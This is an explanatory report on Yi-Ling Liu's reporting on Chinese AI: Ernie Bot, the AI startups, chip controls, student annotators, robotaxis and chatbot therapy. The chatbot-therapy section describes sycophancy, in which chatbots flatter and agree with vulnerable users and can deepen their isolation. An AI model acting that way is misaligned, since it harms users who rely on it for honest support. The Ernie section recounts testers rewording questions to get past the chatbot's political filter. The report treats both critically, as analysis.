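# Yi-Ling Liu's reporting on China's generative AI boom and its AI companies

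## Liu's career and the Chinese AI industry after ChatGPT

Yi-Ling Liu is a journalist and editor who writes about society and technology in China, and lately about artificial intelligence there. She grew up in Hong Kong, graduated from Yale and lives in London, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Yi-Ling Liu*. Her book *The Wall Dancers* (2026) tells the history of the Chinese internet through five people who built on it, wrote on it or censored it. The AI boom she went on to cover took off in early 2023, when Chinese companies hurried to compete with ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI had released a few months before. Such chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

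Liu was a general reporter before she covered Chinese AI. She went to the Associated Press in Hong Kong on a fellowship and freelanced in Beijing from 2018 to 2022, according to the OPC Foundation's *Yi-Ling Liu’s book “The Wall Dancers” published*. She wrote for American magazines and had a column in Rest of World, a nonprofit publication about technology outside the West. Rest of World then hired her as its China editor, Talking Biz News reported, and she later left to work on *The Wall Dancers*. She is now journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

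Her reason for writing about individuals goes back to her move to China in 2017. She told The Wire China that foreign coverage of Chinese technology portrayed the country as either an economic juggernaut or a techno-authoritarian state whose people have no agency. In New America's *It's a Dance. You Learn to be Nimble* (2021), she described how she avoided both extremes by starting with one incident, such as a protest by Meituan food delivery workers, and working outward to a structural problem, in that case the way algorithms drive the workers.

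### The Blued profile

Liu's article on Blued, China's largest gay dating app, shows how she reports on a company that will not talk to her. The founder, Ma Baoli, was a policeman who had secretly run a gay website. Liu proposed a profile of him for the *New York Times Magazine*. Blued's public relations team negotiated with her for three weeks and then politely declined, she recalled at a public talk transcribed in China Books Review's *Yi-Ling Liu on the Changing Chinese Web* (2026).

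When Ma refused to take part, Liu followed the example of Gay Talese, the American writer who profiled Frank Sinatra by interviewing the people around him. She spoke to Blued's users, its investors, former employees and people in Beijing's queer organisations, and the magazine ran the piece in March 2020. (One interview quotes her as listing "Blued employees", but she told The Wire China that her sources knew the company and did not work there.) Liu said the refusal improved the article, which grew from a business profile into a portrait of queer life online. A year later she asked Ma again, for the book, and he agreed.

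Liu called herself a "scavenger" at the same talk, and she does not regard herself as an investigative reporter. Many of her subjects had already told their stories on social media, so she collected the fragments and then pressed for detail. Ma had often mentioned the night in an internet café when he first read a gay novel online, and Liu had him go through it repeatedly, down to who was sitting next to him. This method works well for learning how a technology entered somebody's life. It is poorly suited to finding out how well a model performs or how a chip shortage affects a laboratory, and on those questions her account needs checking against other people's evidence.

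### Dancing in shackles, opening and tightening

The book's title comes from "to dance in shackles", a phrase Chinese journalists began using in the early 2000s for reporting under censorship. Liu heard musicians, science fiction writers and software engineers use it too. In Wilkinson (2026), *It's a myth that Chinese internet users are mindless automatons*, Liu explains it as a push and pull between state and society, in a place "rich with innovation yet rigidly constrained". Her "wall dancers" are people who are good at moving within shifting limits. The wall is the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and, more broadly, the whole system of online censorship.

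Ma is the clearest case. His police career had taught him how officials talk, and he used that knowledge to build a gay dating app, whose users had little official protection. He once shook hands with the premier, Li Keqiang, and told him that he ran it. *“The Wall Dancers” by Yi-Ling Liu*, in the Asian Review of Books, recounts that he later stepped down as the state tightened its regulation of technology companies. Liu looked for subjects who were partly in the mainstream and skilled at this kind of manoeuvring, so her book probably shows more freedom than most people have. Among the five, the strongest counterexample is Lü Pin, a feminist activist who moved to the United States and became in effect an exile.

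To explain why the limits shift, Liu borrows two terms from scholars of China, *fang* (opening) and *shou* (tightening). The authorities loosen control when it becomes so rigid that pressure for reform builds, and tighten it again when openness begins to look destabilising. Her examples include the Cultural Revolution and the reforms that followed it, and the freewheeling late 1980s, which ended in the Tiananmen crackdown. Openings can also serve the state's own ends. A review of the book in Strange Horizons describes how science fiction went mainstream in the mid-2010s, partly because the government thought the genre could show off Chinese imagination.

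Liu told the writer Afra Wang in *We Are All Wall Dancers Now* that technology firms went through the same cycle. In the mid-2010s venture capital poured in and the Communist Party encouraged founders to build boldly. Then the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant, Jack Ma's finance company, and a wider crackdown followed. Liu has dated the crackdown to 2021, while Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead*, dates its start to 2020, the year the Ant listing was halted. Liu thinks the tightening has not ended, "though there are micro-openings around AI".

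The extent of that exception is less clear. Wang, who moderated the public talk, said that AI had gone through a long opening and was now entering its *shou*, and pointed to a new registry for AI services as the sign. Liu agreed that the cycle applied to AI but did not say which phase it was in. The cycle has no fixed length and no measure of when one phase ends, so almost any policy can be made to fit it afterwards. It describes well how founders experienced those years but is a weak way to forecast what Beijing will do next about AI.

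### Ernie Bot

The first large Chinese answer to ChatGPT came from Baidu, the country's leading search company. ChatGPT was not available in China. Some Chinese apps had offered second-hand access to it, but in February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had ordered the big technology companies to stop, and Tencent took several such services down. An executive at another firm told Nikkei that it would have stayed away anyway, because some users were bound to ask about politics and the platform would be held accountable for the replies. The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation* (2023) retells the episode. Chinese developers thus did not have to compete at home with ChatGPT, their strongest competitor, but they were liable for every answer their own products gave.

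Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, played recorded clips in which the bot solved mathematical problems, spoke in Chinese dialects and generated an image and a video. Li blamed "time constraints" for the lack of a live demonstration, according to The China Project's *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*. He admitted the bot was imperfect and said the market had demanded it. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 per cent while he was speaking and closed 6.4 per cent down, a loss of more than $3 billion in market value.

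That first verdict was a reaction to a video, since hardly anyone outside the company had used the product. Some Chinese journalists then got access and wrote friendly reviews, and the shares recovered. The Decoder quoted Jennifer Zhu Scott, a Hong Kong venture investor, who said Ernie was "probably good enough for the Chinese market". Gordon later judged that generation of Chinese models more harshly, as generally worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese. The China Project offered two explanations at the time. Ilaria Carrozza, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, pointed out that Baidu had tried to do in a few months what had taken OpenAI much longer. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, said there were fewer high-quality texts in Chinese to train on.

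The testers' findings on politics were consistent. When Reuters asked about Xi Jinping, Ernie replied that it had not yet learned how to answer. It responded to questions about the Tiananmen massacre or the Uyghurs by asking to change the subject, more than a dozen times in all. The news agency AFP ran a fuller test after the public release on 31 August, and Hong Kong Free Press (2023) published the results. Ernie's answers on Taiwan followed the government's position, and when asked what happened in China in 1989, it replied that it had no "relevant information".

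Wording made a large difference in AFP's test. A question about how many Uyghurs China had detained was blocked, but one that used the official name for the camps, "vocational skills education and training centres", got a full reply in the government's language. The answer to a question in English about Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, praised her contribution to the island's democracy. These results suggest that a filter had been added to a model that had learned more than it was supposed to reveal. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher at Harvard, had said in March that nobody knows how to train a model on most of the internet without it learning basic facts. A developer can restrict the training data or screen the questions and answers, but a coarse screen also blocks harmless requests.

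The timing of the release followed the law. China's interim measures on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. They require such services to "uphold core socialist values", as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains. The government approved a first batch of products the same month, and Ernie gained more than a million users on its first day. In Liu's terms, this was both *fang* and *shou*, because the state opened the market and imposed the rules within a few weeks.

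In October Li went much further, telling an audience in Beijing that the new Ernie 4.0 was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". This time he put questions to it live and had it start a martial arts novel. Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), a Bloomberg report, reported that Ernie had 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT. A good stage demonstration cannot show that a model matches GPT-4 in every respect. Baidu had cited a state newspaper's test for its earlier claim that Ernie beat GPT-4 on some Chinese-language tasks. Looking back, Ding thought the gap between Chinese and American models began to close only in the autumn of 2024.

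Three years later Baidu earns a great deal from AI, but little of the growth comes from its chatbot, Ernie. In the third quarter of 2026 its AI businesses brought in 13.2 billion yuan, about 53 per cent of revenue outside its video arm, according to *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) in the newspaper 中国商报. Cloud infrastructure, mostly computing capacity for other companies, brought in 8.2 billion of that, up 94 per cent in a year. Revenue from AI applications was flat. Advertising fell by 22 per cent, and the Baidu app lost about 104 million monthly users, although Baidu had hoped in 2023 that Ernie would help it win users back.

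In August 2026 Baidu's management promised that Ernie would "return" to the top tier of the industry, but TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) noted that this was still only a target. The company has also changed its mind about giving models away. Li used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", but on 6 November Baidu published the weights of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). This makes it an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

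### The AI tigers and the chip rules

The press soon began calling Baidu's younger competitors the "AI tigers". Gordon lists four of these language-model startups: Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot and Baichuan were founded in 2023, while Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has its roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing. Many of the people behind Chinese AI had known one another for years. WireScreen (2026) found that sixteen of the 52 leading figures on a 2025 list by The Wire China had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing.

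By March 2025, Gordon thought the tigers had been overshadowed by a newer group of firms from Hangzhou, especially DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American investors that January. The Hangzhou firms did get more press attention, but according to ChinaFile, Z.ai was among the ten most-used laboratories on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, throughout the second half of 2025.

All of these companies work under American export controls, which took effect in October 2022 and have since been revised. The controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip restrictions limit what Chinese laboratories can buy, and the equipment restrictions slow down Chinese manufacturers that try to supply substitutes.

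Chips matter so much because of the amount of arithmetic in training. A model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, measuring its error and adjusting its parameters, over and over. Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Base has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word), and Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per active parameter per token:

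6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (33.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia's A100, a leading chip when the controls began, performs at most about 312 trillion such operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 700 years, while ten thousand would finish in under a month if they could exchange results fast enough. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of the chips.

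Gordon's statement that the controls stopped Chinese companies from acquiring Nvidia's AI chips is too strong for the early period. After the Ernie launch, Li indicated that Baidu would train on the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and the revision covered the A800. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese media in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were his company's problem, and that money never had been.

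The restrictions also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The main result is Huawei's Ascend chips, which were still less powerful than Nvidia's when Gordon was writing. At the time, startups such as DeepSeek used them for inference (running a finished model), which is easier to spread over weaker hardware than training.

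## Reporting for Rest of World, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Rest of World published an investigation by its reporters Viola Zhou and Caiwei Chen into data annotation, the hand-labelling of examples that many AI systems need for training. Annotators for driverless cars, for instance, mark which shapes in street footage are pedestrians and which are trees. Liu led the publication's China desk, according to The Wire China's *Yi-Ling Liu on the Chinese Internet Dance* (2026), but the investigation does not mention her. Her own Rest of World articles on Chinese AI came out in 2025 and cover driverless cars and young people who use chatbots as therapists. No other article by her on AI companies, founders, talent or chips was found from the period up to the end of 2025.

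### The student interns

For *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, Zhou and Chen (2023) interviewed students, school staff, managers of labelling firms, a recruiter and labour researchers. Many of them spoke anonymously. One former student, called Lucy in the article, had enrolled in computer science at a vocational school in Shandong to become a programmer. In March 2021 she began a four-month internship at an annotation centre, where she sorted audio files, tagged images of children in surveillance footage and separated trees from pedestrians in driving videos. The school told the whole class that anyone who did not finish the internship would not graduate.

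Chinese vocational students must do an internship, and factories and call centres have long used them as cheap labour. The labelling companies did the same. Managers at three of them told Zhou and Chen that interns cost less than ordinary workers and that the company did not have to pay their social security. Schools often took a commission, which a recruiter in Jiangsu said could be as much as half of a student's pay. Local governments wanted the investment, and the government of Jiuquan, a city in the poor province of Gansu, gave Baidu 30 million yuan (about $4.1 million) when the company set up an annotation centre with a vocational school there.

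Pay varied a great deal in the accounts that Zhou and Chen collected:

| Who gave the figure | Pay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy, Shandong, 2021 | Just over 1,000 yuan a month, about 80% of the local minimum wage | Eight hours a day, with a dormitory place |
| A recent graduate in southern China | About $500 a month | 60-hour weeks, drawing boxes on street footage |
| A manager at a labelling firm | 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, of which the school took 600 to 1,000 | Eight hours a day, six days a week, for more than six months |
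| An official at a school in Zhejiang | 0.32 to 0.38 yuan per annotation | Daily ranking of students by output |
| Students interviewed by the researcher Xia Bingqing, 2018–2019 | Nothing, or a piece rate such as 0.2 yuan per box | Varied |

At 0.2 yuan a box, a student would have to draw 5,000 boxes to earn what Lucy made in a month.

Students could hardly refuse the work, because the school that sent them also decided whether they graduated. The founder of Mengdong, a labelling firm in Guizhou that has worked with Baidu, Alibaba and JD.com, also runs a vocational college. A teacher who worked for both said of the students, "Their teachers are their managers." In 2021 Mengdong employed 1,461 students, who brought in more than 19 million yuan, or about 13,000 yuan each. The company said that it paid them and that rural students could work off their school fees.

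Jenny Chan, a sociologist at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, called such interns "unfree labor" and asked how they could complain to a teacher who had sent them to the job. Her research was on manufacturing, and in 2011 and 2012 she had interviewed 38 student interns and 14 teachers in the internship programme of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Her comment applies a pattern she knew from factories to an industry she had not studied in the same way, though Xia's interviews with student annotators suggest the same pattern.

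It is harder to establish whether the companies broke the law. In January 2022 the Ministry of Education required employers to pay interns the minimum wage and banned school commissions and "simple, repetitive work". Lucy's internship, the Zhejiang programme and Mengdong's figures all predate those rules. The clearest later case is Jiuquan, where a student wrote on the mayor's online message board in 2022 that the school had forced more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu replied that it was not aware of the situation and had urged its service providers to respect labour rights. Zhou and Chen wrote only that some internships "could be considered a violation".

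Their headline is less careful. One business owner estimated that students made up 20 to 30 per cent of China's annotators, and a manager said 60 per cent of his were students. If the first estimate is about right, most annotators are not students, and Chinese AI draws on student labour but does not depend on it. An earlier Sixth Tone report from Guizhou, where hundreds of students labelled data after class, took a more favourable view of the work and called the centres a boon to young people and their poor families. According to another Sixth Tone article, inland cities wanted the centres because the cities had no computing power, technical talent or venture capital, and labelling needed only patient workers. But the jobs seldom led to better ones. Lucy stayed on for a year as an employee, left because of the pay and went into marketing. The internship, she said, "wasn't even a stepping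 stone" to software engineering.

### Driverless cars

Some of the footage that students labelled was used for automated driving, the subject of Liu's first AI article of 2025, *China's vision for a driverless future is miles ahead of everyone else's* (Liu, 2025). Rest of World promoted the article that August with a forecast that by 2030 a fifth of new cars sold in China would be fully driverless and 70 per cent would have advanced assisted driving.

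The forecast combines two quite different technologies. Engineers grade automated driving by level. A Level 2 car helps with steering, acceleration and braking while the driver stays in charge. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its permitted area.

The one-fifth figure is several years older than Liu's article. According to Caixin Global's *China Wants Self-Driving Tech in Half of New Cars by 2025* (2020), a Chinese plan that year set targets for Level 4 cars to be on the market by 2025 and make up 20 per cent of sales in 2030. Huawei, which sells technology to carmakers, later predicted a share of more than a fifth, according to Yicai Global's *Autonomous Car Sales Should Make Up 20% of All in China*. The number probably began as a policy target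 and became a prediction as people repeated it.

It looks very unlikely that a fifth of the new cars sold in China in 2030 will be driverless. Chinese buyers take more than 20 million new cars a year, so a fifth would be over four million in that year alone. Goldman Sachs expected China to have 632,000 robotaxis on the road by then, according to an article on the blog Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews (2025). The rest would have to be private cars, but the Oman Observer's *China delays production of self-driving cars* reported that as of December 2025 the industry ministry had approved only two limited taxi services at Level 3.

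The 70 per cent is much closer, at least if "advanced" is defined generously. About 10 per cent of new cars in China had Level 2 systems in the first half of 2020. *Half of New Cars Sold in China Have L2 Assisted Driving Tech* (Xiao, 2025) put the share above 50 per cent by July 2025, and *China's Edge in Autonomous Driving Tech Wins Recognition* (Du and Zhong, 2026) put it above 60 per cent for all of 2025. Carmakers should reach 70 per cent well before 2030 if "advanced" means Level 2, but they have further to go if it means only the more capable systems that the industry calls Level 2+.

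Liu attributes China's lead to politics. The summary at the top of the Rest of World article contrasts "strong government backing and strict regulatory oversight" in China with piecemeal laws and slower adoption in the United States. Beijing backed the technology by listing autonomous driving among the key technologies in its Made in China 2025 plan, and by August 2024 the police had issued 16,000 test licences and cities had opened more than 32,000 kilometres of road for testing, according to Li (2025), in *How China's robotaxis jumped to top of ranks worldwide*. *Robotaxis*, an academic article from Bond University in Australia, makes nearly the same argument as Liu and adds that Chinese rules moved liability from manufacturers to operators.

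The article on Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews instead attributes China's speed to fierce competition and strong supply chains, and Du and Zhong also stress the completeness of Chinese industry. These factors explain Level 2 better than Liu's explanation does, since it spread because carmakers fitted it to ordinary cars and people bought them. Liu's explanation works better for robotaxis, because companies need government permission to run cars without drivers.

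#### How far ahead?

Human Progress' *China's Amazing Vision for a Driverless Future* quotes the central comparison in Liu's article. Five Chinese firms operated 2,300 robotaxis in 30 cities. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and was then the only American company charging robotaxi fares, had just over 700 in five cities.

That lead over Waymo did not last. By June 2026 Waymo had 3,500 vehicles in 11 cities and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week, or about 20 per vehicle per day. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that an industry index ranked Waymo first, ahead of the Chinese companies Baidu (with its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. Grayson Brulte, who helped produce the index, still thought Americans underestimated how far the Chinese had got.

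Fleet size is a crude measure. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* cites an estimate that Chinese operators had driven 149 million autonomous miles and American ones 106 million, but warns against relying on it because companies mix supervised with driverless miles and disclose their data unevenly. City counts have a similar problem. *特斯拉Cybercab正式投入运营，中国无人驾驶何时迎来无方向盘时代？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counted only a dozen or so cities with fully unmanned service a year after Liu had counted 30, most likely because some of her 30 still had safety staff in the cars. Stanford CIS carries the opening of a Business Insider article by writers who have ridden in robotaxis in both countries and complain that people often describe China as either "way ahead or way behind". Liu's headline takes the first view, but the evidence on robotaxis suggests that the two countries are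 closer to even.

#### Accidents and the state's response

The worst accident before Liu's article involved a private car. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed seconds after its driver took control back from the assisted-driving system, and three people died. Regulators then finalised stricter rules for such systems, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). The crash shows why the middle levels of automation are awkward, since a driver who has stopped paying full attention may have only a few seconds to understand a dangerous situation and act. Robotaxis avoid this handover, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*. Mercedes-Benz dropped Level 3 from its latest model update in early 2026, although Chinese interest in it is still growing.

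Robotaxis have had their own failures, several involving Baidu's Apollo Go. One of its cars hit a jaywalker in Wuhan in 2024, causing minor injuries. In August 2025, the month of Liu's article, another drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. Burnett (2025) reported in *Baidu robotaxi crash reignites China AV/ADAS concerns* that bystanders used a ladder to get the passenger out unhurt. A more serious crash followed that winter in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. The car belonged to a company called Hello, and the authorities suspended its service in the city, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. Caixin Global's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) reported that Baidu supplied Hello with self-driving technology, had sold it a batch of robotaxis, and did not comment on the accident.

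Then, in March 2026, dozens of Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Mobility Global's *Baidu robo-taxi system failure in Wuhan, China disrupts traffic, raises safety concerns* attributes the outage to a system malfunction. Such a fault can stop a whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects one car. Beijing responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, including for companies uninvolved in the outage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

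This complicates Liu's argument about regulation, because a central government that can open roads quickly can also halt an industry's expansion overnight, repeating the cycle of *fang* and *shou*. In this case, the tightening was not a retreat. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) reported that Shenzhen said in June 2026 it would let companies test fully driverless vehicles on public roads, and that Shanghai announced a zone for large-scale deployment in August.

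In July the industry ministry issued a mandatory safety standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Kong (2026), in *自动驾驶全球领先，中国做到了*, explains its two main demands: an automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. The standard also ends the assumption that the driver is always to blame. Manufacturers will have to prove their cars safe and keep monitoring them on the road.

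Huxiu's reporting suggests that China's stricter rules delay new robotaxi designs and raise costs. In September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Texas after certifying the car itself. Chinese robotaxis must still have a steering wheel, and Huxiu does not expect the first models without one until 2027. It puts the cost of a Chinese robotaxi at about 2.1 yuan per kilometre, compared with Tesla's own estimate of 0.8 yuan for the Cybercab, partly because Chinese rules require laser sensors and backup systems that Tesla leaves out. The piecemeal American system that Liu's article contrasts with China's therefore allowed a car without a steering wheel first, but a few months of service are not enough to show whether that car is also safer.

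### Chatbots as therapists

Liu's second article of 2025, *Young people in China are embracing AI therapy*, came out in October. It is closer to her earlier work because it starts from what people do with a technology. Young Chinese told her chatbots saved them time and money and were more discreet than a therapist. Liu also reported on the risk of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

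Other reporters found the same attractions. BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'* describes Holly Wang, 28, who talked to DeepSeek every night before bed, including about her grandmother's death, and thought it better than the paid counselling she had tried. A woman in Shine's *AI as the new emotional band-aid* hoped DeepSeek could deal with her smaller worries so she could space out her paid sessions, but she kept her childhood trauma for a human therapist, who could read her face. The Star's *Why Chinese youth are turning to AI amid growing mental health crisis* (2026) adds wider reasons: a shortage of counsellors, a strong stigma around mental illness, and the pressure on only children to fulfil their families' hopes.

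A chatbot offers only partial privacy. Global Voices' *Despite risks, Hong Kong teenagers turn to chatbots for counselling* (2025) describes Jessica, a Hong Kong teenager who spent three to four hours a day with a chatbot modelled on her favourite singer. She preferred it to friends and family because it "won't remember or judge you, and it won't tell anyone else". An app like this keeps a conversation private from a mother or a classmate, but the conversation still passes through a company's servers, where its handling depends on the company's policies and the law.

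#### How agreement can do harm

Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers tune a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The model learns to agree, along with more useful habits such as politeness.

Suppose a depressed student tells a chatbot that all her friends are tired of her. A sympathetic reply reasonably accepts that she feels hurt, but it may also accept her claim about her friends, for which the chatbot has only her word. This looks like a second opinion. Her next message treats the claim as settled, and the chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, is likely to build on it. If she asks whether she should stop seeing these friends, the agreeable answer is yes. She then sees less of the people who could have shown her that she was wrong, and has more reason to return to the chatbot.

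A therapist named Chen told Sixth Tone that treatment sometimes requires confrontation, for instance when a client is hiding self-harm, and that she deliberately makes clients uncomfortable so that they face what they are avoiding. She thinks AI instead accommodates or even reinforces destructive patterns. The same article describes Xiao Yun, who became deeply attached to Doubao, the AI assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, after being diagnosed with severe depression. Jessica also said she had become "a little dependent" on her chatbot, but credited it with improving one of her relationships.

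Chen has a professional interest in the answer, and cases like these cannot show how often such harm occurs. Stories like Holly Wang's also don't show that chatbots work as treatment, because a person can feel understood without recovering.

The better evidence comes from software designed for therapy. KrASIA's *AI may offer a listening ear* reports on a randomised trial, with 210 patients, of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Among those who used it for about six hours over four weeks, depression symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent. Caixin Global's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026) reports 50 per cent remission over eight weeks in trials of a certified digital treatment for depression from Wonder Lab, a company in China. Some of these patients would have improved anyway, so the percentages overstate the software's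 effect. Still, the trials make it hard to argue that a machine cannot help. They offer little evidence about DeepSeek or Doubao, which are general assistants that nobody designed or tested as a treatment for depression.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to warn users against excessive use, assess their dependence, and intervene when they show signs of addiction or extreme distress. Intervening could break the spiral of agreement when it is most dangerous. But a company can only assess users' emotional states by monitoring what they write, and many of these users chose a chatbot because they thought nobody was watching. The draft also focuses on dependence and leaves open how to judge the quality of a reply. The co-founder of Mood Journey,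 a Chinese mental health app, told Caixin Global in 2026 that the industry still had no mature way to assess and verify its chatbots' replies.

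## Liu's account of Chinese AI competitiveness in 2026

Liu made her most direct comparison of the Chinese and American AI industries in a few sentences of a 2026 interview with The Wire China. She said China was good at building hardware and the United States at software. She said Chinese companies had little venture capital (money invested in young firms in exchange for a stake), so they built a lot of apps and pushed them into everyday use as fast as they could. In the United States, she said, star researchers left to found laboratories that promised superintelligent technology, and raised "a ton of capital".

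Liu made these remarks in an interview, and her book covers other subjects. None of the five people in *The Wall Dancers* builds language models, although Chen Qiufan, a science fiction writer, used to work for Google and Baidu. Their story relates to AI through censorship. In 2011 Eric Liu, another of the five, joined a team of 120 people who deleted posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. One person checked 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds, according to Rebecca Liu's *Why We Misunderstand the Chinese Internet* (2026), a review in The Nation. Yi-Ling Liu told The Wire China that AI increasingly automates such work, though it still involves human judgment.

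### Hardware and software

Liu is right about hardware if the word means cars and robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total. For the first time, Chinese manufacturers supplied more of them than foreign companies did. Liu's example is the carmaker BYD, which sells internet-connected cars from Thailand to the Middle East.

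Afra Wang gave another example on a podcast with Liu, transcribed in Made in China Journal's *Dancing in China's Digital Space*. Bambu Lab, a company in Shenzhen, turned the 3D printer from a hobbyist's machine into one that almost anyone can use. Earlier printers needed constant attention because a failed print could end as a tangle of plastic. Bambu Lab added a camera that watches for this, a cheap laser sensor and an AI model from Tencent that generates 3D designs. Wang said the company had combined parts available from Shenzhen's suppliers without inventing any groundbreaking technology. But the software that catches failed prints does much to make the machine easy to use, so it is hard to say whether this is a success in hardware or in software.

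The United States is ahead in one area of hardware, advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and DeepSeek used them to train the models that made it famous. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reports that chip firms lead a list of China's top 50 AI companies, but the list compares only Chinese companies, so it can't show that their chips match Nvidia's.

China is also better at software than Liu's summary suggests. Her examples of Chinese technology succeeding abroad include TikTok, the shopping app Temu, the social network Xiaohongshu and Alibaba's Qwen language models, all of which are software. Her contrast works best if "hardware" means manufactured goods and "software" means the most capable AI models.

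### Venture capital and quick products

Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, nearly twelve times the $9.3 billion they put into AI in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

That count leaves out what large companies spend from their own budgets. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year from one company, nearly twice what private investors put into all Chinese AI firms in 2024. Some prominent young researchers, including one of the developers of DeepSeek-V2, have also chosen to join big technology companies. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarises a Chinese article on their reasons, and one explanation was the collapse of the 2023 boom in language-model startups. Venture capital is scarce for Chinese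 startups, but the industry as a whole has more money than Liu's remark implies.

MiniMax, one of the AI tigers, fits her description well. It makes companion apps, in which users talk to an artificial character, and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its Chinese app, Xingye, and the global version, Talkie, together had more than 147 million users by September 2025, according to company filings cited in The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026). By September 2026 the whole industry was under similar pressure. Lucia's *Better Models Aren't Enough* (2026) described competition in China as turning to cost, products and paying users.

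Government policy is another reason for the hurry, alongside scarce capital. The "AI+ Initiative", first outlined in 2024, is meant to embed AI in all sectors of the economy, and the recommendations for the next five-year plan formalise it, as Kong and Li (2026) explain in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*. Even a company with plenty of money would have good reason to follow that policy, so Liu's explanation is incomplete without this second cause, especially for products that businesses and public bodies buy.

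Some Chinese companies also compete on price. In February 2026 MiniMax advertised its M2.5 model as "intelligence too cheap to meter", according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*. The model cost $1 an hour to run at 100 tokens a second, or about $2.80 per million tokens. Moonshot's most expensive Kimi subscription, however, cost $1,908 a year, fairly close to the $2,400 OpenAI then charged for ChatGPT Pro.

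### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an exception to Liu's contrast because it is a Chinese company that behaves like the American laboratories she describes. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses computer models to trade shares. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research before American export controls cut off sales. DeepSeek therefore started with a patient owner and a large stock of good chips, both of which most Chinese startups lacked.

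In July 2024 Liang gave a long interview to the Chinese business publication 暗涌 Waves. He said that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and that he had no plans to raise money soon. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to learning less from the same data.

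Liu could reply that DeepSeek, though an exception to her generalisation, supports her explanation for it. She attributes the rush to build apps to how Chinese companies are financed, and Liang, who did not depend on venture investors, did not rush to build them. However, one company with an unusual founder is weak evidence that financing shapes how a laboratory behaves.

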